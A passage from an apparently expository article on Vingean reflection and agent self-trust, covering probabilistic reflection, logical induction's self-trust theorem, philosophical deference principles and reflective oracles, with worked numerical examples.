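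- If two answers are acceptable, so is any mixture of them, because both are certain of the required claims.
- If a sequence of assignments approaches a limit, and acceptable answers to them also approach a limit, then the limit of the answers is an acceptable answer to the limit of the assignments.

A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment is an acceptable answer to itself. The last of the three facts depends on the margins. The probabilities 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on are all below 0.3, but their limit is not, so a rule about exact values could fail at the limit. But if the limit lies strictly between a and b, all members of the sequence from some point on do too.

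The proof gives no method for calculating the probabilities, and no program could calculate them. Every theorem of the background theory has probability 1 and every sentence the theory refutes has probability 0, and if the theory contains arithmetic, no program can reliably separate these two groups. The agent is therefore logically omniscient about its background theory, so it handles the envelope bet about π no better than the standard model does.

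The agent also cannot be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. If it were certain that its probabilities obey both the principle and the usual laws, it could work through the argument about S and conclude that P(S) is exactly 0.3. It would then know that S is false and give it probability 0, not 0.3. So the agent is right about each of its probabilities, to within any margin, but cannot be certain that this holds in general. Similarly, the ideal knower knew only truths but did not know that it did. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that presented the result, says that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a computable version of the theory and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it.

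### Löb's theorem with high probability in place of proof

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem applies to agents of this kind. The probabilistic version would be that if the agent can prove "if my probability for φ is at least 0.99, then φ", it can prove φ.

Löb's proof uses the fact that if T proves φ, T also proves that it does. With probabilities, however, an agent that gives φ at least 0.99 can in general be certain only that it gives φ more than some number below 0.99, such as 0.9899. The proof's self-referential sentence L becomes "if my probability for L is at least 0.99, then φ". The argument establishes only that φ follows if the agent's probability for L is slightly higher than 0.99, so the agent cannot conclude L, and the proof cannot continue.

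Armstrong also showed, by taking φ to be 0 = 1, that no other proof could succeed. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can also prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is less than 0.99. It can therefore prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. The probabilistic Löb theorem would then let it prove 0 = 1.

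The agent gives every claim of the form "if my probability for φ is at least 0.99, then φ" a probability of at least 0.99. If P(φ) is below 0.99, the agent is certain that the condition fails, and so is certain of the claim. Otherwise it already gives φ itself at least 0.99. It can't give every such claim a probability of 1. If φ is equivalent to "my probability for φ is below 0.99", the claim is equivalent to φ, which has a probability of exactly 0.99. The agent is still far better off than the proof-based parent, which could establish such claims only for sentences it had already proved.

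Löb's theorem implies that Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable, but the probabilistic reflection principle leaves similar sentences open. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic Löb theorem that would settle one of them, "this sentence is probably true". If "probably" means with probability above ½, the reflection principle allows the sentence to have probability 0, ½ or 1, and gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

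The old limits return if the agent wants to base its probabilities on what it knows to be provable. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) gives axioms for probabilities that apply to sentences about probability. Under one of its rules, whenever the system proves φ, it also proves that φ has probability 1. The paper shows that no consistent system with these axioms can prove the general claim about itself, "whatever this system proves has probability 1". The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If it could also prove the general claim, it could prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

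A weaker condition would be enough for a parent: that it could be certain of φ, supposing its successor had proved φ. Cieśliński and colleagues ask whether a consistent system can prove that every sentence has probability 1 *given* that it is provable, whenever the probability that it is provable is above 0, but they knew of no answer. Such a system would have to prove that its own consistency has probability 1. This does not obviously conflict with Gödel's theorem, because in their systems a sentence can have probability 1 without being true.

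The axioms are inconsistent with one stronger form of self-knowledge, the principle that if φ has probability 1, then it is certain that φ has probability 1. The converse, that if it is certain that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1, can be added without inconsistency.

### An agent that is certain somebody will act

Armstrong concluded that identical agents of Christiano's kind could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. But trust between successive agents also produced the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein found in 2014 that the paradox affects this system too.

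In one version, an agent wants somebody to press a button and uses the same probabilities at every step. At step 1 it presses the button unless it is at least 90% sure that somebody will press it later. This threshold rises to 99% at step 2, 99.9% at step 3, and so on. Suppose that at some step n its confidence in a later press were below the threshold, so that it pressed the button.

1. A press after step n + 1 is also a press after step n, so the agent is no more confident of that. Its confidence therefore also falls short of the higher standard for step n + 1.
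2. By the reflection principle, it is certain that its confidence falls short of that standard.
3. It knows its own rule, so it is certain that it will press the button at step n + 1.
4. It is therefore certain of a press after step n, which contradicts the assumption that its confidence was too low.

So the agent never presses the button, yet it is certain that somebody will, because its confidence must meet every one of the rising standards. For any particular step, it is also certain that nobody presses the button at that step or earlier. Campbell-Moore points out that Christiano's system always contains a pattern like this. For some property, it assigns probability 1 to "some number has the property" but probability 0, for every n, to "one of the numbers up to n has it".

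The obvious remedy is to add a law, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, that the probability of "some number has the property" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Campbell-Moore's theory can satisfy a version of this law. Cieśliński and colleagues include it in their stronger system, which is consistent but ω-inconsistent, like the theory of truth behind Gorbow's knower. The system's purely mathematical theorems are all true, so the trouble is confined to its claims about probability, but that is still awkward for an agent that needs to reason about its own future confidence.

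### A market in sentences

An agent with limited time cannot have the probabilities that Christiano's principle describes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that revises its probabilities every day and obeys the laws of probability only in the limit. The paper treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 40 cents on day n means that the agent's probability for φ that day, Pₙ(φ), is 0.4. The agent has to buy or sell at its own prices. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

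The traditional betting argument requires that no bookmaker be able to take the agent's money for certain. Only a logically omniscient agent can meet this requirement, since the bookmaker may know a theorem that the agent has not yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore restrict the opponents to efficient traders. A *trader* chooses a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, and it is efficient if the time it takes to choose on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. To value its shares on any day, one considers every combination of truth values that the theorems published so far have not ruled out.

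Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $4.50. From then on, it pays 50 cents each day for something worth $1, so its gains have no limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the deductive process has published "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

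The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a *logical inductor*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates the criterion more briefly and calls the approach "a partial solution" to logical non-omniscience.

The algorithm that meets the criterion starts from the case of a single trader, whose orders depend on the day's prices. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can't profit, because it only buys sentences priced at $1 and only sells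 sentences priced at $0. The algorithm looks for fractions so close to these prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain can never exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar.

Continuity matters for the same reason that Christiano needed margins. If a trader bought S at every price below 30 cents and sold it at every other price, the market would have no acceptable price. If its orders instead changed continuously from buying to selling as the price rose, there would be a price at which it did neither.

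The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one. It gives each trader k every possible budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could exceed the budget. It then multiplies the resulting orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them up, including one more trader each day. These weights keep the combined losses to $2 at most. If trader 3 could exploit the market with a budget of $5, the combined trader would receive 1/256 of its unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the others, so its gains would be unlimited too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader can never gain more than $1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

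Under this criterion, prices must come to reflect any pattern in the truth of sentences that an efficient trader could profit from. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and that each output takes far longer to compute than the last. A logical inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that the nth output will be one of the three, although the deductive process may not confirm it for centuries. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" when n is large. So it can be unsure of the result of a calculation whose definition it knows, as the envelope bet required, and still have well-founded expectations about that result.

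A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic also learns to trust that theory, but only partly. By day n, it becomes nearly certain that no proof in the theory of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction, however fast the computable function f grows. It learns the same about ZFC, a stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent for proofs of every length approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

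### What the market learns about its own prices

A logical inductor can assign prices to sentences about its own prices. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down efficiently, and a range from a to b. The introspection theorem says that for any margins δ that shrink towards 0, some errors ε also shrink towards 0, such that on every day n:

- If a + δ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − ε.
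- If Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δ or above b + δ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < ε.

Suppose the range is 0.6 to 0.8, and on some day δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. If the price of φₙ is between 0.61 and 0.79, the agent is more than 98% sure that the price is between 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem does not cover prices within 0.01 of either end. Christiano's agent is uncertain only about differences smaller than any positive fraction, whereas a logical inductor makes larger errors about itself, which shrink with time.

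To repeat the 0.3 paradox, let each Sₙ be equivalent to "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 0.3". The prices of these sentences approach 0.3. If they stayed noticeably lower, the shares would always pay out, so traders would buy them, and if they stayed noticeably higher, traders would sell them. The prices settle so close to 0.3 that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

The agent's view of its future prices matters more for Vingean reflection. Let f(n) be a day later than n. Today's price is nearly equal to the price that the agent expects on that later day:

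Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n, and ≈ means that the difference tends to 0 as n grows. Once the agent has learned how its expectations work, it will not think a sentence unlikely while expecting to find it likely later.

The self-trust theorem concerns the cases in which it becomes confident. Let w be 0 if the later price of φₙ is p or less and 1 if the later price exceeds p by more than a small margin, with a steady rise in between. Then

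Eₙ[φₙ · w] ≳ p · Eₙ[w],

where φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that tends to 0". Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above p, it gives φₙ a probability of at least about p now. This is a deference principle, with the agent's later self as the expert.

Suppose the agent gets a new bridge design every day, and let φₙ be the claim that a long calculation will show design n to be safe. Today the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that after a month's thought it will give φₙ a probability above 0.95. Ignoring the small errors, it must then give a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 that it will be that confident and the design is safe. If its later probability for φₙ will be either 0.96, with a 20% chance, or 0.1, then today's probability is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.27. So the agent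 can doubt that the bridge is safe and still be ready to accept its later judgment, without knowing what reasoning will lead to it.

The gradual rise in w lets the agent trust its later self in general but overrule it when it knows that the later self faces a paradox. One example is the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the agent should give it probability 0 rather than 0.5. A sharp cut-off would therefore make the theorem false.

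### From trusted beliefs to trusted successors

The theorems give no guarantee about the prices on any particular day. If someone replaced all the prices for the first million days with nonsense, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because traders could make only limited gains from a finite number of mistakes. The theorems also apply to endless sequences of similar questions, such as one bridge design a day. A parent that has to decide once whether to build a particular successor can't use them to determine whether its prices are already reliable enough.

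The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by trying possible lists of prices in turn and checking each against every combination of truth values. If a strategy involves 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm makes no decisions, even about which questions are worth thinking about.

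They also show that no computable method can both obey the laws of probability in the limit and become certain of every general claim whose instances all turn out to be true. A logical inductor therefore remains unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, however many proofs it checks.

The self-trust theorem suggests that agents that use logical induction might tile, and Alex Appel tried to find out in 2018 whether they do. *Tiling Agents*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, lists Appel's posts "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" and "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", which, as their titles suggest, did not settle the question. The page also shows that work on tiling resumed in 2025, with a lecture series by Demski and a post by James Payor called "Working through a small tiling result".

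Part of the difficulty is that the self-trust theorem is about whether sentences are true, while a successor has to choose between actions. To approve the successor, the parent must compare what the successor will do with what would have happened otherwise. An agent that knows its own program may be nearly certain that it won't take a particular action. Traders then have little chance to profit from correcting its beliefs about what would follow if it did, so those beliefs are almost unconstrained.

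Small errors can also add up over many generations. Suppose an agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and it hands over to a new version every day. On day n, its judgement of the new version can be off by up to 1/n. This error tends to 0, as the theorems require, but the errors between day 1,000 and day 1,000,000 could add up to about 6.9, far more than the maximum possible difference of 1 between the best and worst outcomes. If the daily error were at most 1/n², the total from day 1,000 onwards would be at most about 0.001, even over an endless line of successors. The self-trust theorem does not establish how fast the errors shrink, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time relates to the speed of convergence.

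## Treating the better reasoner as an expert

Philosophers were studying trust in one's later opinions long before anyone designed a logical inductor. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's probabilities should satisfy

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x.

Philosophers call the rule P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r the reflection principle. P₀ stands for your probabilities today, P₁ for your probabilities tomorrow, and the bar means "supposing that". For example, if you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 0.8, you should give it 0.8 now under that supposition. Christiano's reflection principle is instead about an agent's knowledge of its present probabilities.

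The logician Haim Gaifman gave the idea a more general form in 1988. He defined an *expert* for you as any source of probabilities that you would follow in this way, whether or not it is your later self. Both versions are *deference principles*, rules for how your probabilities should depend on what you suppose an expert's to be. They suit Vingean reflection because you can use them without knowing what the better reasoner thinks, as long as you know how your opinion would change if you did.

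Suppose you might buy a painting that may or may not be by John Constable. An art historian has examined it, and you think there is a 50% chance that the historian gives "it is genuine" a probability of 0.9 and a 50% chance that the historian gives it 0.4. If the historian is an expert for you, your own probability must be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Now suppose buying the painting would earn you £1,000 if it is genuine and lose you £1,000 if it is fake. At 0.65, you expect to make £300 by buying. If you let the historian decide, the historian will buy at 0.9, with an expected profit of £800, and decline at 0.4. That gives you £400 on average. You do better by handing over the decision, although you can't predict what the historian will choose.

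None of this helps you find an expert. Spohn (2023) points out in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* that "trust the experts" becomes a tautology if an expert is defined as someone you trust.

### When the later opinion is the worse one

Van Fraassen's principle has well-known exceptions. If you will be drunk, brainwashed or forgetful tomorrow, you have no reason to adopt tomorrow's opinions today. Spohn's remedy is to apply the principle backwards in time as well. If you have forgotten why you held an opinion yesterday, yesterday's self is the expert. Suppose you remember working out whether your car would pass its inspection, but not the answer, and you think it equally likely that you arrived at a probability of 0.9 or 0.4. Then your probability today should be 0.65, as in the historian example.

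The general version, which Spohn calls the full reflection principle, requires you to defer to whichever of two states of opinion you take to be superior. If your opinions change, the forward and backward versions can't both apply to that change, because you would have to defer to each state over the other. Spohn also argues that every change is either favourable or unfavourable, so the principle always applies. A week in which you learn one thing and forget another looks like a counterexample. You could split it into a favourable change and an unfavourable one, but Spohn leaves open how to apply the principle to several changes in a row.

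Spohn lets the person concerned judge which opinion is superior. Someone who thinks an epiphany has put them in a better position can follow the principle perfectly, so any argument about epiphanies needs a basis other than the principle.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) deals with lost information differently. If you have evidence X that your adviser lacks, you should follow what you expect the adviser would think if they had X too. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a *guru*. For instance, you may have seen a forger's receipt for the painting that the historian doesn't know about. You can still trust the historian's judgement completely, but you should use the historian's probability given the receipt. This separates how well someone reasons from how much they know, which is useful for Vingean reflection. But it doesn't help with a later self who is drunk, because that self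 has lost judgement as well as evidence.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Even a perfect reasoner may have reason to doubt its own reasoning. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, describes a perfectly rational pilot who hears from ground control that there is a 99% chance the air is about to lose oxygen. The lack of oxygen would make the pilot's beliefs slightly irrational while everything still seemed fine. In fact the air stays normal and the pilot keeps reasoning perfectly. But until ground control calls back, the pilot would be overconfident to be certain that its reasoning is still perfect.

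Philosophers call an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose that two historians, Anna and Ben, have examined the painting, and that one of them is the ideal judge whom you want to follow. All three of you know what is in this table, but not which row is true:

| The painting | Your probability for this | The expert | The expert's probability for "genuine" |
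|---|---|---|---|
| is genuine | 0.5 | Anna | 0.9 |
| is fake | 0.5 | Ben | 0.2 |

Anna is modest, because her 10% probability for "fake" is also a 10% probability that Ben is the expert. Now suppose the expert's probability for "genuine" is 0.9. That happens only in the top row, so you should then be certain that the painting is genuine. The simple principle fails because it tells you to give "genuine" a probability of only 0.9.

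The averaging fails too, because your expectation of the expert's probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while your own probability is 0.5. You could make the two match by raising your probability to ⅔, but the original problem would remain: supposing that Anna is the expert, you would still be certain of "genuine".

Elga shows that the conflict is general by applying the simple principle to the claim "Q is the ideal set of probabilities". Supposing that Q is ideal, you must give this claim probability 1, so by the principle Q must give it probability 1 too. The same is true of every set of probabilities that you think might be ideal. You can therefore obey the principle only if you are certain that the ideal reasoner has no doubts about being ideal.

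The remedy is to notice that the supposition contains news for the expert. If you suppose that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow, you shouldn't simply adopt a forecaster's probability for rain. You should adopt the forecaster's probability *given* the umbrellas. Elga treats the supposition that Q is ideal in the same way:

P(H | Q is ideal) = Q(H | Q is ideal).

Anna would be certain that the painting is genuine if she learned that she was the expert, so both sides equal 1 and the rule holds.

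The clock in Elga's title has a minute hand but no markings. You glance at it and become 99% confident that it reads 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18, which is the right level of confidence if it really reads 12:17. If it reads 12:18, you should take 12:19 more seriously and be only about 66% confident. If it reads 12:16, the same is true of 12:15. So you think that your 99% is probably too high and certainly not too low. It is usually irrational to stay 99% confident while thinking this. Elga compares it with an optimist who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, but who admits to often being overconfident about such things and never underconfident. The clock is an exception because 66% is the ideal confidence only if it reads 12:16 or 12:18, and your claim is true in both cases.

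McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones, and that the criticism based on the clock does not account for this. Even if that is right about the clock, Elga's general argument requires only that a rational person can sometimes be unsure which opinions are rational.

### Letting the expert decide

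Elga's rule is consistent with modesty, but it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Anna and Ben swap places in the table, so that Ben is the "expert" if the painting is genuine and Anna is if it is fake. This expert always leans the wrong way. But if you and Ben learned that he was the expert, you would both become certain that the painting was genuine, so Elga's rule still holds. The rule constrains what you think of the opinions the expert would have after learning who the expert is, but it barely constrains what you think of the opinions the expert actually has.

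Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, from whom the numbers in the table come, propose a condition between the two rules. You *totally trust* an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is your own expectation. X could be the profit from a deal, or it could be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, in which case the estimate is just a probability. The "at least" is what makes room for modesty. When you suppose that Anna is the expert, your probability for "genuine" rises above hers, to 1, and the condition allows that.

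| | Expert leans the right way | Expert leans the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability for "genuine" if it is genuine | 0.9 (Anna) | 0.2 (Ben) |
| Expert's probability for "genuine" if it is fake | 0.2 (Ben) | 0.9 (Anna) |
| Simple principle | fails | fails |
| Elga's rule | holds | holds |
| Total trust | holds | fails |
| Your expected profit if the expert decides whether to buy | £500 | −£500 |

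When the expert leans the wrong way, an expert probability of at least 0.9 that the painting is genuine means that it is fake. Your own probability that it is genuine, given that the expert's is at least 0.9, is therefore 0, and total trust fails. If you decide for yourself, your expected profit is zero whether or not you buy. So you should let the expert decide in the first case but not in the second.

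Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if, in every decision problem, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert decide as by choosing any particular option yourself. They compare letting the expert decide to giving someone power of attorney.

One half of the proof starts from a failure of total trust. Suppose that when the expert values a deal at £100 or more, you expect it to be worth only £80. Suppose also that the expert must choose between the deal and a fixed £99, and never values the deal at between £99 and £100. The expert will take the deal exactly when you expect it to be worth £80, and the £99 otherwise. You would therefore rather take the £99 yourself than let the expert choose.

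For the other half, suppose that you totally trust the expert but would still rather choose some option yourself. Ignoring ties between options, this leads to a contradiction:

1. Define the *gain* from an option as what it would earn you beyond what you would get by letting the expert decide. You expect a positive gain from your option. So must at least one of the people who might be the expert, because if none of them did, total trust would prevent you from expecting one.
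2. Look through all the options and all the possible experts for the largest expected gain. Call it g, and the option M.
3. Any possible expert who expects a gain of g from M must also think M the best option. If they preferred another, they would expect an even larger gain from that.
4. So whenever the expert expects a gain of g from M, the expert chooses M, and the gain is zero. But by total trust you should expect it to be at least g.

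Trust has to cover the expert's estimates of every quantity, because trusting its probabilities for claims isn't enough. Dorst had conjectured that it would be, if conditional probabilities were included, but a computer search found a counterexample. It has three possible worlds, to which you give probabilities 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 in them. You trust the expert on each claim taken singly. Whichever world is actual, the expert expects to profit from the bet, by 6.90, 0.30 or 0.60 respectively. By your own probabilities, though, you expect to lose 0.26, so you shouldn't let the expert place the bet.

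Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure, if a wide range of measures counts as reasonable. Expecting them to be more accurate only by squared error, the usual measure, does not guarantee total trust.

Most real experts deserve trust only on some questions, and even on those the simple principle can be too strict. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a weather forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on a quarter of days, 60% on half of them and 0% on the rest. The extreme forecasts are always right, but after a forecast of 60% it rains only half the time. You are offered a bet that wins 45p if it rains and loses 55p if it doesn't. Rain is 50% likely overall, so on your own you would decline. If the forecaster decides for you, it will take the bet after forecasts of 100% and 60%, and you will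 gain 8.75p on average. You would do better still if you could hear the forecast first and decline at 60%. But someone who has to delegate the decision in advance, as a parent does when it builds a successor, is right to delegate it to this forecaster.

The theorem assumes that the expert uses your utilities, so it would not have justified Kasparov in letting Deep Blue choose his moves.

### Knowing that you are unreliable

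Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, consider whether you could yourself be the expert who leans the wrong way. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong, and argue that you should respond very differently to discovering each. If you learn that your hunches about paintings are no better than a coin toss, you should stop relying on them. Hunches that you know are wrong four times out of five are useful, because you can bet against them, but your considered opinion is then no longer anti-reliable.

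Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken about a subject you can reasonably think you are. For a single yes-or-no question, the limit is that you can't consistently think your present judgement is worse than guessing. If you give a claim probability 0.7, and know that you do, you think there is a 30% chance that you lean the wrong way. That chance can never exceed 50%, because you would then lean the other way.

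Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees when it comes to real people, and describes cases in which believing oneself to be an anti-expert makes a person more rational. The simple argument assumes someone who knows their own probabilities and can revise them all at once. People often can't, so a gambler who keeps feeling sure of the wrong horse may do well to remember that this keeps happening.

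### Deferring to one's more considered values

A later self may have thought more about what it wants, as well as about the facts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend reflection to this case. Their agent starts with a coarse description of an action A and, by thinking about it, distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. Their *refinement reflection principle* is

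U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

U₀(A) is the value the agent puts on A now, u₁ and u₂ are the values it will put on the two versions after thinking, and q is the probability it will then give to the first version, supposing that it does A. The agent doesn't yet know u₁, u₂ or q. The principle requires only that U₀(A) equal the value the agent expects to put on A after thinking.

In their main example, a baker and an arborist both want a rare orange. Suppose the baker values sharing it at 5 and walking away at 6. The baker thinks there is a 50% chance that some reflection would reveal that the rind matters, for its zest. In that case, a share with the rind would be worth 9 and a share without it 1, with each equally likely. If the rind doesn't matter, every way of sharing is worth 5. The average value of sharing is 5 in both cases, as the principle requires. But a baker who thinks first can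 ask for the rind if it matters and walk away if it doesn't. Thinking first is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5, compared with 6 for walking away at once.

London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before acting has positive expected value. In the example, the gain comes from having more options to choose from, so the baker benefits without expecting sharing in general to look better after reflection.

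The result applies only to changes that the agent regards as clarifying its existing values. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what a person cares about, and it is hard to see how the theorem could cover them. A person who expected to leave a cult's retreat with different values would have no reason to treat their later self as an expert on their present values.

### Better informed or better at reasoning?

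These models describe experts with more information much more easily than experts who reason better. Elga, like Dorst and colleagues, gives everyone probabilities over a set of possible worlds, and a claim is in effect the set of worlds where it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so everyone in these models is logically omniscient. Like the standard model of rational choice, the models therefore have trouble with the envelope bet, in which your friend has computed a digit of π. Spohn excludes such questions from the start, writing that the epistemology of the formal sciences is "not amenable to the present methods".

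You can get around this by treating the digit like a coin toss, with one "world" where it is even and another where it is odd, although one of them is impossible. If you give each a probability of ½ and your friend is certain of the right answer in both, the simple principle holds, and the theorem correctly implies that you should let your friend choose the envelope. But the model then represents a friend who did the calculation in the same way as one who looked inside the envelopes. It also leaves out the arithmetic that connects the digit to everything else you believe, so it can't represent how you might have worked out the answer yourself, or how much another hour's thought would help.

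Elga's pilot example casts doubt on whether an ideal reasoner should be omniscient. If the pilot has just proved a theorem, the warning about oxygen seems a good reason to be less than certain of the theorem, even though the proof is correct. Some philosophers conclude that ideal rationality doesn't require certainty about logic, but others think it does.

Gaifman himself worked on removing the assumption, and in 2004 he published a way for reasoners with limited resources to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. London and Mohseni remove a related assumption. Their agent has not yet thought of every distinction that matters, but it has consistent probabilities for those it has thought of. Logical induction goes further. Its self-trust theorem has roughly the form of total trust in a single claim, and the agent's later self can be better simply because it has done more reasoning.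 But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and it covers no expert other than that later self.

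## Modelling ideal reasoners as equals

Deference is of little use when each reasoner is trying to work out what the other will think. Opponents in a game each need to know what the other will do, whereas an art historian can judge a painting for you without knowing what you think of it. A different approach looks for a class of ideal reasoners who can all reason about one another, including about reasoners exactly like themselves.

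### Why simulation fails

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but this fails when two programs try to predict each other. If program A decides what to do by running program B, and B decides by running A, then A starts to run B, which starts to run A, and so on. Neither ever produces an answer, however fast the computer is.

The game of matching pennies shows that perfect mutual prediction can lead to a contradiction, not just a loop. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine players that are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If the first player is going to play heads, the second can predict this and will play tails. But the first can predict that too, and so would play tails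 instead. The same problem arises if the first player is going to play tails. The economist Ken Binmore concluded that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

It does not help to give the players a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with this device can predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that also has one. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes the resulting hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own.

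Game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomise. If both players in matching pennies choose heads with probability ½, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. But game theory needs a list of the players, separate from the description of the world they act in. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which a player reasons about an opponent as an ordinary part of the world, just as it would about a rock or a cloud.

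### Questions about programs that use the oracle

A *reflective oracle*, O, is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult O themselves. The programs may also toss coins. A question consists of a program M and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
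- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

For a program that tosses a fair coin, O(M, 0.4) must be 1 and O(M, 0.6) must be 0, but O(M, 0.5) could be 1 always, never or 73% of the time. Each answer is independent of the others, even when the question is repeated.

Now consider a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, and then outputs

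M = 1 − O(M, ½).

Let r be the probability that the oracle's answer is 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

1. If r is less than ½, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so r would have to be 1.
2. If r is more than ½, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so r would have to be 0.
3. If r is exactly ½, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules then allow a random answer, so r can stay at ½.

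Only the last case is consistent. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of ½, the same argument gives r = 0.7, so the program outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time. A program can estimate its own probabilities to any precision by querying the oracle with a series of thresholds, and ten well-chosen queries narrow the range to less than 0.001. But it cannot use the oracle to test whether a probability exactly equals the threshold, as it would need to do to create a contradiction.

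To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a single list that gives every program a probability of outputting 1 and every question a probability of getting the answer 1. They then revise the list by looking one step ahead. If a program's first step is to toss a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two programs it might continue as. If its first step is to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probability for that question. A question about M gets a new probability of 1 if M's listed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal. Kakutani's theorem, also used to obtain the probabilities for Christiano's agent, guarantees that this revision can leave some list unchanged.

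The proof also covers programs that might run forever. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if M's probability of outputting 1 were any number from 0.4 to 0.7.

### How the oracle leads to Nash equilibrium

An agent that has to choose between actions 1 and 0 can use the oracle to find the better one. Its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that simulates the world once with each action, gets utilities u₁ and u₀, and then outputs 1 with probability

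(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

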